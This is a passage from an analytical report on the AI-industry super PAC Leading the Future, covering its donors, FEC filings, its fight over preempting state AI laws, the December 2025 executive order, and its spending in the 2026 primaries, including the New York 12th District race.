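Transformer concluded in the week of the launch that LTF's purpose was to throw money at politicians "to discourage AI regulation". QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a page by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, goes much further and says LTF's main goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means". Much of QuitGPT's case concerns what individual donors want for their own businesses, such as military contracts, which is weak evidence of LTF's programme. Its point about state laws is more relevant. Both a16z and OpenAI had supported the ten-year moratorium, which contained no federal rules to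 replace the state ones.

Vlasto rejects the charge. He told CNBC that LTF does not oppose state laws and wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", and he pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. LTF backed the bill after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. LTF then spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, its first target from November 2025, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

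LTF's endorsement of the RAISE Act shows that it can accept a state AI law, so QuitGPT's description is wrong as it stands. But the endorsement is fairly weak evidence that LTF supports regulation, because it came only after the governor had removed much of what the industry disliked. Even then, a16z's allies in the American Innovators Network objected to the law.

Bores has also described negotiating with a16z over the bill. He had already agreed that its strictest provisions should apply only to the largest companies, and he asked the firm's policy staff how to define a small developer. The staff proposed any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*. Bores took this to exempt every company in the world. This is one side's account, but the figure is consistent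 with the firm's published tolerance of a $100 billion threshold in Texas.

LTF can fairly be described as opposing strict AI regulation, especially by states. Saying that it opposes AI regulation in general overstates its position, though that is close to the effect its success would have had in 2025. No federal standard was ready to replace state laws, so overriding them would have left AI developers with fewer rules.

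Public First, the rival network, has fought attempts to override state laws, but it also accepts preemption under some conditions. Its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". The two groups disagree mainly about how demanding a federal law must be before it can replace state laws. Carson's condition gives states a reason to keep legislating, because their laws put pressure on Congress to offer something substantial in exchange for preemption. LTF sees each new state law as adding to the problem it wants Congress to solve.

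### The White House's objection

LTF's position on AI was close to that of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, but the White House turned against the group in October 2025. Its organisers had not consulted Trump's staff before the launch, and officials feared that a group supporting both parties could help Democrats win back seats in Congress. One official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing. The phrase referred to Vlasto's years working for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader. The official added that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The remarks appear in *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*.

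The quarrel was about party control, and LTF probably could not have avoided it. LTF needed friendly Democrats as well as Republicans to get a law through the Senate, but the White House wanted as few Democrats in Congress as possible.

Trump supporters later announced their own $100 million AI effort, the Innovation Council. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found that the council had stayed out of primaries in which LTF had already spent more than $22 million, and that its super PAC appeared to be defunct. A spokesperson replied that the council's spending plans had never depended on the super PAC.

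Andreessen and Horowitz still owed LTF $25 million when the warning came, and they paid it four months later. They had less to fear from the White House than most donors did. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that Andreessen often spoke to Trump by phone about technology policy. A former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) found that a16z was "regularly the first outside call" for senior officials and Republican congressional aides considering moves on AI.

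### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first person outside government the organisers called. He supported the plan and helped coordinate it with Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise. The attempt failed, and Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that Congress had now rejected a moratorium twice.

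Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump instructed federal agencies to pressure the states in several ways.

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
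- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to federal broadband money left over after the building of networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.
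- Trump's advisers would draft a bill for Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sacks said child safety rules would remain in place, which suggests that the administration meant to leave them alone. However, the order does not stop the administration from challenging those rules. It bars the draft bill from preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, but its sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exception.

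It is uncertain how much of this came from a16z. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg's finding that the firm influenced the order's contents, and a source close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm had helped draft it. A White House spokesman replied that only the country's interests guide the administration's decisions, and McCune said that Trump alone had made its AI policy.

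The order's wording is some evidence that a16z influenced it. One of Trump's stated reasons is that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". A month earlier, Andreessen had written that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The order also relies on a legal argument that the firm had promoted, based on the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states, and it bars a state from burdening that trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. On 2 September 2025, two a16z executives published a paper applying the doctrine to state AI laws, three months before Trump told his task force to use the same argument.

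Other people were making this argument too. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, cited the a16z paper in the footnotes to his House Judiciary Committee testimony, directly after an article by Kevin Frazier on the limits of state AI laws that had come out a week earlier. The overlap in wording is consistent with a16z helping to write the order, but White House lawyers could have produced much the same overlap just by reading the published debate. The anonymous source is better evidence, but described only help with the drafting, which is well short of control.

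The legal argument has a serious weakness. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that restricts the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. After that decision, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state AI companies alike would be hard to strike down.

LTF had little to do with the order, because it had barely begun to spend money and its relations with the White House were poor. a16z's lobbying and personal connections mattered far more. But the firm still needed the super PAC after the order, because state laws stay in force until a court strikes them down, the next president can withdraw an executive order, and only Congress could set a lasting national standard.

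### The firm's proposal for a federal law

A16z published its own plan for Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, in the week after the order. Several of its nine parts, such as public money for research, worker training and shared computing power, would be uncontroversial in most of Washington. Its central proposal is that Congress should regulate how companies develop AI models, because models cross state lines, while states should punish harmful uses through their laws on consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety.

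On this point, a16z asked for less than Trump had. His order singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. The firm wrote that civil rights law should apply to any company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring or housing. Under its proposal, though, Colorado's duties on companies that build such tools would probably still be a federal matter.

Under the firm's proposals, children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent. If a company knows a user is between 13 and 17, it would have to offer parents control over privacy, content and hours of use, and remind the user that the system is not a human or a licensed professional. Companies would also need procedures for users who mention suicide.

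The requirements in the section on AI models are much lighter. Developers of powerful base models would disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages and types of input it handles, and its terms of use. They would not have to report safety incidents or publish their safeguards against catastrophe, which are the main duties in the New York and California laws. A federal office would test models for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons and evading human control. The firm does not propose requiring developers to submit their models or allowing a bad result to delay a release.

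One of a16z's arguments for this restraint is weak. The firm writes that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But AI could still help attackers more, and in the same passage the firm accepts that AI lets people with minimal technical skills attack critical infrastructure.

Doug Calidas, a lobbyist for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes a16z on state laws, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the proposal would reveal only the most basic facts about a model and do nothing to reduce the dangers. His criticism is accurate for model development but ignores the proposal's sections on children and existing law. Birnbaum and Seddiq also report that Microsoft and Amazon had signalled to legislators that they could compromise on a federal standard, while a16z rejected any significant new duties on AI development. Jai Ramaswamy,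 the firm's chief legal officer, defended this refusal with the argument about costs to startups.

Opposition to preemption had not faded. Nearly 300 state legislators signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican against curbing state AI laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with his own, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that key Republicans were using a16z's plan as the starting point for a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, later told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". A16z's plan did offer something in place of state laws, but Democrats who backed a bill based on it would have to give up the incident reports that New York and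 California had just made compulsory.

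## The $25 million gift and the April 2026 filing

Leading the Future filed its report for January to March 2026 on the morning of 15 April. The fourteen-page report lists only one contribution, the $25 million that completed a16z's pledge.

### The quarter's accounts

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on 1 January | $39,271,171.77 |
| Contribution of 11 February | $25,000,000.00 |
| Bank interest | $225,222.23 |
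| **Total receipts** | **$25,225,222.23** |
| Payments to affiliated committees | $13,000,000.00 |
| Running costs | $351,523.72 |
| **Total payments** | **$13,351,523.72** |
| Cash on 31 March | $51,144,870.28 |

The contribution made up 99.1% of LTF's receipts, and interest made up the rest. LTF reported no money from people who give $200 or less in a year, whose gifts federal committees report as a single total. It had reported none in 2025 either. A super PAC with donors this rich has little reason to look for small gifts, so the zero is weak evidence about public support for LTF's aims. It does mean LTF had no wider base of donors to fall back on if one of its few large donors stopped giving.

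The parent committee was cheap to run. Besides fees to its main consultant, Prusik Partners, it paid about $43,000 for insurance, $29,000 to compliance consultants and $658 to a law firm. Interest on its bank balance covered nearly two-thirds of all these costs. LTF spent $89,000 on polling in October 2025 but bought none this quarter.

Without the second instalment from a16z's founders, $25 million paid in February, LTF would have ended March with about $26.1 million. It could still have made all its spring transfers to affiliates. Axios reported that LTF held $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing on another $20 million. Without the February payment, it would have held about $6.5 million, so the payment accounted for nearly four-fifths of LTF's reserve for the general election.

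When the gift arrived, LTF had spent only about $35,000 since the start of the year and still held roughly $39 million, so it did not need the money immediately.

The rival network had about as much cash. According to Axios, nearly all of it was in the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and its three super PACs reported less than $3 million between them. LTF's $51 million was in a super PAC, which can spend everything it has on elections, unlike such a nonprofit, so the similar totals overstated how evenly matched the two sides were.

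### Where LTF's money had come from

Leading the Future's previous report, filed on 30 January, covers the four and a half months from the group's formation to the end of 2025. Together, the two reports account for everything the parent committee received up to 31 March 2026.

| Source | August to December 2025 | January to March 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz, through a16z | $25,000,000 | $25,000,000 | 66.2% |
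| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25,000,000 | $0 | 33.1% |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | $0 | 0.1% |
| Bank interest | $210,579 | $225,222 | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **$50,310,579** | **$25,225,222** | **100%** |

Perplexity was the only company on the list besides a16z, and LTF had earned over four times as much from its bank as it had received from Perplexity. Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, two other backers from the launch announcement, do not appear in LTF's own reports because they gave to its affiliates. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that Conway had given $500,000 to Think Big, the Democratic arm. Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican arm.

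With these gifts included, outside donors had given the three super PACs $75.85 million by the end of March, 98.9% of it from four people. Only two of the four gave after September 2025. Citation Needed's running total of contributions to the parent, LTF, was still $75.1 million after the network's last advertising campaign began in mid-October 2026. The February gift was therefore the last large contribution to LTF on record.

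The January report shows that LTF's 2025 transfer to its nonprofit, Build American AI, was $500,000, paid on 9 October, rather than the $5 million NOTUS seems to give. The report is less complete about the Brockmans. For Anna Brockman, who gave $12.5 million, the address, employer and occupation fields each contain a note that LTF had asked for the information. The law requires a committee to make its best efforts to get these details but does not require it to refuse money from a donor who leaves them out.

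### Whether the firm or its founders gave the money

The donor page of the April report has three entries, all dated 11 February. Leading the Future lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management LLC, at the firm's offices on Sand Hill Road in California, with the note "see attribution below". Andreessen and Horowitz each have an entry for $12.5 million, marked "partnership attribution". The page total is $25 million, not $50 million, so the personal entries split the company's gift between the two men rather than record additional gifts. The August 2025 contribution was reported the same way.

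Journalists and researchers differ on whether to attribute these entries to the two men, their firm or both. Bloomberg Law named the two men as the donors, and NOTUS wrote that each had given "personally" in 2025. Transformer's tracker classes both as individuals, with $25 million apiece, and leaves out the firm. Citation Needed lists the men's gifts separately but also credits a venture capital firm with $50 million. The Campaign Legal Center's study of the industry's spending counts Andreessen and Horowitz among "key individuals", alongside companies such as Anthropic. Axios attributed the money to the firm and its co-founders together. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of LTF, thought the money looked like "a partner donation from a16z".

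The critic was right. Under FEC regulations, a contribution from a partnership counts as coming from both the partnership and its partners, and the same rule applies to a limited liability company (LLC) that chooses to be taxed as a partnership. The partners can divide the contribution according to their shares of the profits or agree on another division, but if they choose another division, the cost may reduce only the profits of the partners named. The rule comes from the system of contribution limits, which a wealthy person could otherwise evade by giving again through a partnership. Contributions to super PACs have no limit, so here the rule affects only disclosure.

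A16z has many partners, so the even split between Andreessen and Horowitz suggests either that the two founders alone own this LLC in equal parts or that they agreed to cover the whole contribution. The filing does not show which. In both cases the money came out of profits that belonged to the two founders. Their colleagues did not have to contribute, and neither did the pension funds and endowments that invest with the firm, although a venture firm's profits begin with its investors' money.

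The firm's company made the payment. The gift was "personal" in that Andreessen and Horowitz bore the cost, but calling it that hides the firm's role. Horowitz had announced in 2023 that the firm would support candidates, the firm's policy staff wrote the programme that LTF's aims resemble, and the money came from an account in the firm's name. If the two men had wanted to act as private citizens, they could have written their own cheques, as the Brockmans did.

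The LLC's tax status also determined how much the public learned. An LLC that chooses to be taxed as a corporation is treated as one, and a super PAC that takes its money has to report only the company's name. If A16Z Capital Management had been set up that way, the April report would not have had to name Andreessen or Horowitz.

Counts of corporate money in politics depend on whether a contribution is attributed to whoever made the payment or whoever bore the cost. LTF itself had received $75.1 million in contributions by 31 March. Companies paid $50.1 million of that, or 67%, but bore the cost of only $100,000, or 0.1%. Both figures are consistent with the same two reports.

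Whether a16z's gifts count as personal or corporate can reverse a comparison of corporate giving to the rival networks. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is undisputed corporate money. If a16z's gifts count as personal, known corporate giving to the LTF network comes to only $350,000, from Perplexity and Lonsdale Enterprises, and the supporters of AI safeguards appear to have most of the corporate backing. Counting a16z's gifts as corporate puts the LTF network ahead by more than two to one. The count by payer is better for examining how business tries to influence AI law, because a16z's founders were pursuing their firm's published policy, while the count by individuals is better for judging how concentrated political giving has become.

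### Announced and filed totals

LTF has repeatedly announced larger sums than it reported in its filings, and once announced a smaller sum. In January 2026 it said the whole network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, NOTUS reported. In April it announced $15 million for the first quarter and a new total of $140 million, according to Benzinga, a financial news site. The filed figures below cover the three federal super PACs the network had at the time and exclude transfers between them.

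| | Announced for the network | In federal filings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 31 December 2025 | $125 million | $50.9 million | $74.1 million |
| Cash on 31 December 2025 | $70 million | $49.6 million | $20.4 million |
| Raised January to March 2026 | $15 million | $25 million | −$10 million |
| Raised by 31 March 2026 | $140 million | $75.9 million | $64.1 million |

Bloomberg Government gave the 2025 total as $50.8 million, but the parent's own report shows $50.3 million, probably because Bloomberg added the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale and left out the interest. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million is about $5 million too high, apparently because it counts one transfer twice, once when LTF received the money from its donors and again when Think Big received it from LTF.

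The April figures give the best clue to the large gaps. The parent committee alone received $25 million between January and March, so the announced $15 million cannot be the total the network received. The figure makes sense if LTF counts donations when they are promised. In that case, the a16z payment added nothing to the total in February because LTF had already counted it in 2025, and the $15 million came from somewhere else.

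The January figures fit this explanation well. LTF said at its launch that "more than $100 million" had already been *committed*. The two $50 million pledges and the gifts from Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity add up to $100.85 million. At the end of 2025, half of each large pledge was still unpaid, which accounts for $50 million of the $74.1 million gap. The remaining $24 million or so probably went to parts of the network that do not report to the FEC, most likely Build American AI.

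If instead all $125 million had arrived by December, the network would have had to spend $55 million in its first four and a half months to have $70 million left. Its federal super PACs had spent about $1 million, so Build American AI would have had to spend most of the rest, but the only large campaign it had announced had a $10 million budget. If $50 million was still unpaid, the network had spent only about $5 million, which is much more believable for a group that had entered two congressional races and was partway through one national campaign.

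The Tech Oversight Project, unsure whether the February money was new, accused LTF of touting $15 million when "in reality" its haul had come from Andreessen and Horowitz. The parent committee's haul did come from them. But LTF had announced less than its report showed, so it does not seem to have exaggerated, and the $15 million was most likely separate money whose source is not listed in the April report.

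On this reading the $140 million has three parts. Donors named in federal reports had paid $75.85 million by the end of March. Another $25 million was the Brockmans' unpaid second instalment. The remaining $39 million or so has no publicly known donor. Some of it may have been further promises, and some may have gone to state committees, which report to their own states.

A16z paid its half of the outstanding pledges in February, but the Brockmans did not pay theirs. Totals that include pledges can mislead readers long afterwards. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that the Brockmans had given LTF $50 million that year, but the filings show that they gave $25 million, all of it in 2025.

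The $39 million is harder to resolve. As NOTUS explains, a nonprofit that avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat" in its advertising only has to file an annual tax return stating the total it raised. Build American AI's returns could confirm or refute the estimate of about $24 million for 2025, but they would not show who gave the money.

a16z's founders supplied two-thirds of what the parent super PAC received, but this uncertainty makes their share of the whole network's money unclear. It was closer to 43% if the unnamed $39 million was real money from other people, and higher if some of that money was theirs.

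### The letter to five House Democrats

On the day LTF filed its report, fourteen advocacy groups asked five House Democrats in a letter to reject its support. LTF had recently endorsed all five: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) organised the letter. The other signatories included Common Cause, which campaigns on money in politics, Friends of the Earth, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, and several children's online safety groups.

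The letter calls LTF's donors "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and argues that Democrats should not accept help from people who profit from government contracts and surveillance technology. It also objects to LTF's programme, arguing that overriding state laws would remove protections for children, consumers and creative artists while leaving regulation to the president. In the signatories' view, the industry was trying to win through elections what it had failed to get from Congress.

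The objection to the donors is fairly well supported. The Brockmans were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Fortune, and a16z's founders had given millions to a pro-Trump group in 2024. The letter overstates the evidence when it says that money came from Trump's allies "atop" Palantir. The filings show no gift from Palantir, and the only visible link is Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder whose own business gave $250,000 to American Mission. The press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), exaggerated further with a headline about "Trump-Backed AI Super PACs", even though Trump's staff had warned donors away from LTF six months earlier because it also supported Democrats.

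The letter also put LTF's funding at "over $50 million", the total in the January report. The report that LTF filed the same day raised the total to $75 million, so the signatories had understated it by a third.

The letter's signatories say that large majorities worry about AI's effects on children, jobs and privacy, citing polls by Quinnipiac University and by groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. Such worries are a reason to want regulation, but they do not show whether people would prefer state or federal rules, so LTF could accept these polls and still call for a single national law.

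LTF's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, took roughly that position. In a statement carried by Axios on 16 April, they said LTF would keep choosing candidates based on their commitment to a national framework that creates American jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". They repeated their arguments about the economy and China but did not respond to the complaints about their donors or name any protection the framework would contain.

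The promise to protect families may mean that LTF felt vulnerable to its critics on that subject. But the five Democrats had no bill to read, so they could not check whether a national law would fulfill the promise.

Rejecting the endorsement would also have hurt LTF less than the letter suggests. A member of Congress can disown a super PAC's support but cannot stop it from spending. LTF stood to lose the appearance of support from both parties. For the five members, the endorsement had seemed to carry no political risk. After the letter, accepting LTF's help meant answering for its donors in a year when many Democratic voters were hostile to both Trump and the technology companies.

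## What the money paid for in the primaries, February to August 2026

Leading the Future (LTF) left the advertising to its affiliates. Between February and June 2026, it sent $15 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. It also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida in that period.

### From donor to advertisement

The quick reports that super PACs file on large advertising purchases do not name donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is on the other side of the AI dispute, filed a typical one. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists only the committee, the firm it paid, the candidate and the prices of a television purchase and a digital one.

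A reader can trace Think Big's money to LTF but not to individual donors, because LTF pools their contributions in one bank account. Think Big had received $5.5 million before LTF sent it another $5 million in February. By the end of April it had spent $6.7 million, according to a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), so it must have started using the new money by then. But LTF's older reserves could have covered that transfer several times over, and the filings don't separate Andreessen's money from Brockman's.

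Andreessen and Horowitz had supplied about 66% of LTF's receipts, and LTF supplied all but $500,000 of Think Big's money, so their estimated share of Think Big's funds was about 65%. By the end of June, LTF had transferred $43.5 million but had received only about $26 million from other sources, including bank interest. Even if LTF spent all its other money first, at least $17 million of what it transferred came from a16z's founders.

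LTF was the only donor to American Mission Florida, which backed Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. The Campaign Legal Center quotes an April report by Florida Politics that Donalds had gained 14 points in the Tampa Bay area and 7 in the Panhandle, the two areas where the committee had concentrated its advertising. The advertisements may have helped, but a candidate's own campaign often concentrates on the same places. The federal totals below exclude spending on state races like this one.

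### The primary record

Think Big and American Mission spent about $27.4 million on federal primaries. They supported 35 candidates, 14 Democrats and 21 Republicans, and opposed only one, Alex Bores. The table shows the five largest sums and all the network's races in Texas, Illinois and North Carolina.

| State | Candidate | Network's position | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Alex Bores (D) | Opposed | $8.16 million | Lost |
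| Illinois | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Supported | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Illinois | Melissa Bean (D) | Supported | $1.14 million | Won |
| Utah | Ben McAdams (D) | Supported | $1.13 million | Won |
| New York | Ritchie Torres (D) | Supported | $1.11 million | Won |
| Texas | Chris Gober (R) | Supported | $747,000 | Won |
| Texas | Tom Sell (R) | Supported | $578,000 | Won after a runoff |
| Texas | Jessica Steinmann (R) | Supported | $511,000 | Won |
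| North Carolina | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Supported | $509,000 | Won |
| Texas | Jace Yarbrough (R) | Supported | $129,000 | Won after a rival withdrew |

Bores's race alone accounted for 30% of the spending. Excluding that race, the network spent similar amounts on the two parties, $9.1 million on Democrats and $10.2 million on Republicans. Its attacks were less even-handed. When the network had spent $24.7 million, Citation Needed listed $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans.

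By early summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by LTF had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jackson had lost. Zac Moffatt, one of LTF's two leaders, told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed the group to expand. The network had claimed victories in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois, though more than half of its Illinois money had gone to Jackson.

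Several of the wins probably owed little to LTF. The network spent money on Sell's primary only in the runoff, after he had taken 40% of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share. Yarbrough became the nominee when the second-placed candidate dropped out. In New York, Torres and another House member, Joe Morelle, had "relatively uncompetitive primaries", according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress said that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway.

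Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that these groups want "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to change anyone's mind. That fits the Texas candidates, several of whom called for faster AI development on their campaign websites. But the New Jersey Globe reported that Think Big also spent about $650,000 on Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, even though his own advertisements disparaged AI data centres. Menendez was already in Congress and likely to stay there, so the money looks more like an attempt to win goodwill than to elect a kindred spirit.

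### The advertisement for Chris Gober

Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, was running for an open Republican seat in Texas. American Mission spent about $372,000 broadcasting one advertisement for him before the March primary. It called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune reported that the closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". It did not mention state AI laws, federal preemption or any rule Congress might pass.

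American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, so this is one of the Texas races where its spending could have affected the result. But voters learned nothing about AI policy from the advertisement, so Gober's victory is weak evidence of support for LTF's programme among Texas Republicans.

Think Big, which is funded by the same parent committee, ran an advertisement in Utah recommending the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the news organisation Bellingcat into more than 300 online video campaigns, identified both advertisements. The super PACs of Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience, in advertisements that didn't mention AI either.

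Both networks have a reason to avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements, because voters distrust it. Politicians can still find out who paid, as they could with Fairshake's advertisements in 2024. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who is spending on their behalf.

### New York's 12th District

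Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from his Manhattan seat. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would almost certainly decide who replaced him. Bores promised to pursue rules in Congress like those of the RAISE Act.

LTF's early advertisement about a "patchwork" attacked state AI laws directly, but others focused on immigration enforcement, which mattered more to Manhattan Democrats. *The Influence Machine*, an essay on the industry's political spending, reports that these advertisements accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had worked at Palantir. ICE is the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The essay also notes that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale helped fund the network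 behind these attacks. However, his company's recorded gift went to American Mission, so it did not pay for Think Big's advertisements.

Think Big had spent about $2.4 million against Bores by the end of April and $4.2 million by early June, and it spent roughly $8.2 million in total. If the founders' 65% share of its funds applied evenly across its spending, about $5.3 million of that total was theirs.

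The attacks also brought in money for Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, said they disgusted him and put $3.5 million into the super PAC You Can Push Back. Dream NYC, which got most of its early money from an Anthropic employee, ran an advertisement about Think Big's donors. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported spending $3.9 million to support Bores by 9 June. The whole Public First network eventually spent about $13.1 million, probably most of it in the last two weeks.

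News outlets reported very different totals for the race, partly because they counted different groups. Most of the money came from the six sources below. The figures for Larsen and for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, are what they gave rather than what their groups spent.

| Source | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Public First's super PACs | For Bores | About $13.1 million |
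| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | For Bores | $3.5 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | At least $0.6 million |
| Stand for New York (Bloomberg) | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | More than $3 million |

These sums total at least $38.4 million. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, found just over $39 million of outside spending in federal records, so the table covers nearly all of it.

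The smaller totals are also consistent with the table. Transformer showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him in early June, before the largest purchases. The $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers only Public First. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of about $18 million for Bores, which includes Larsen's group, and Rogelberg gives $19 million. Both are slightly above the table's $17.2 million, perhaps because Dream NYC kept spending after early June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million, the amount the two large AI networks spent for and against Bores, excluding Larsen and Dream NYC.

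Nuestro PAC is the hardest group to classify. It describes itself as a Latino group, but spent its money attacking Lasher in a race with no leading Latino candidate. One of its main donors had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. City & State suggested that the gift might make the group part of the AI fight, but nobody has shown that Schmidt's fund intended the money for this race.

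Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, came third with 11%. NOTUS called Lasher's win one of LTF's first victories in a competitive election.

LTF probably did not decide the result. Lasher, a state assemblyman and former Nadler aide, had endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, and Rogelberg reports that he was expected to win. Outside groups spent at least $20.2 million to help Bores or hurt Lasher, slightly more than the $18.2 million they spent to help Lasher or hurt Bores. The $8.2 million attack on Bores could still have moved enough votes to decide a four-point race, but without it outside groups would probably have spent far less on his behalf.

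LTF also gained little on policy, because Lasher supports strict AI rules too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg writes that Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

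### The effect on other legislators

LTF's spending against Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, and Molly White had interpreted it that way before the vote. Kovacevich described it as a threat to target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores saw it the same way, telling supporters on election night that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example".

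It is hard to tell whether the warning worked, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of the reason. *The Influence Machine* makes the most direct claim, repeating an online analysis in which unnamed AI policy contacts in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised not to take positions in favour of AI safety. The claim is plausible, but it is third-hand and names neither the members nor the advisers.

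The competing interpretation is that LTF made Bores famous and drew attention to the issue it wanted to keep quiet. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF intervened and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the advertising seemed to have mainly raised his profile. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

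Calvin's comparison gives LTF too much of the credit. Few voters know a state assemblyman at the start of a congressional race, and Bores gained support while his allies were spending millions to promote him and his opponents were attacking him. Voters' interest in AI was also rising nationally. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI rose in importance more than any other issue, though it still ranked only 29th of 39. Rising electricity bills, new data centres and fears about jobs, rather than the Manhattan primary, could explain much of that increase.

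LTF's response to the result was muted. Josh Vlasto, its other leader, told Axios only that LTF would keep backing supporters of a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that LTF knew it had not caused the defeat, but Lasher's own views on AI explain the lack of celebration at least as well.

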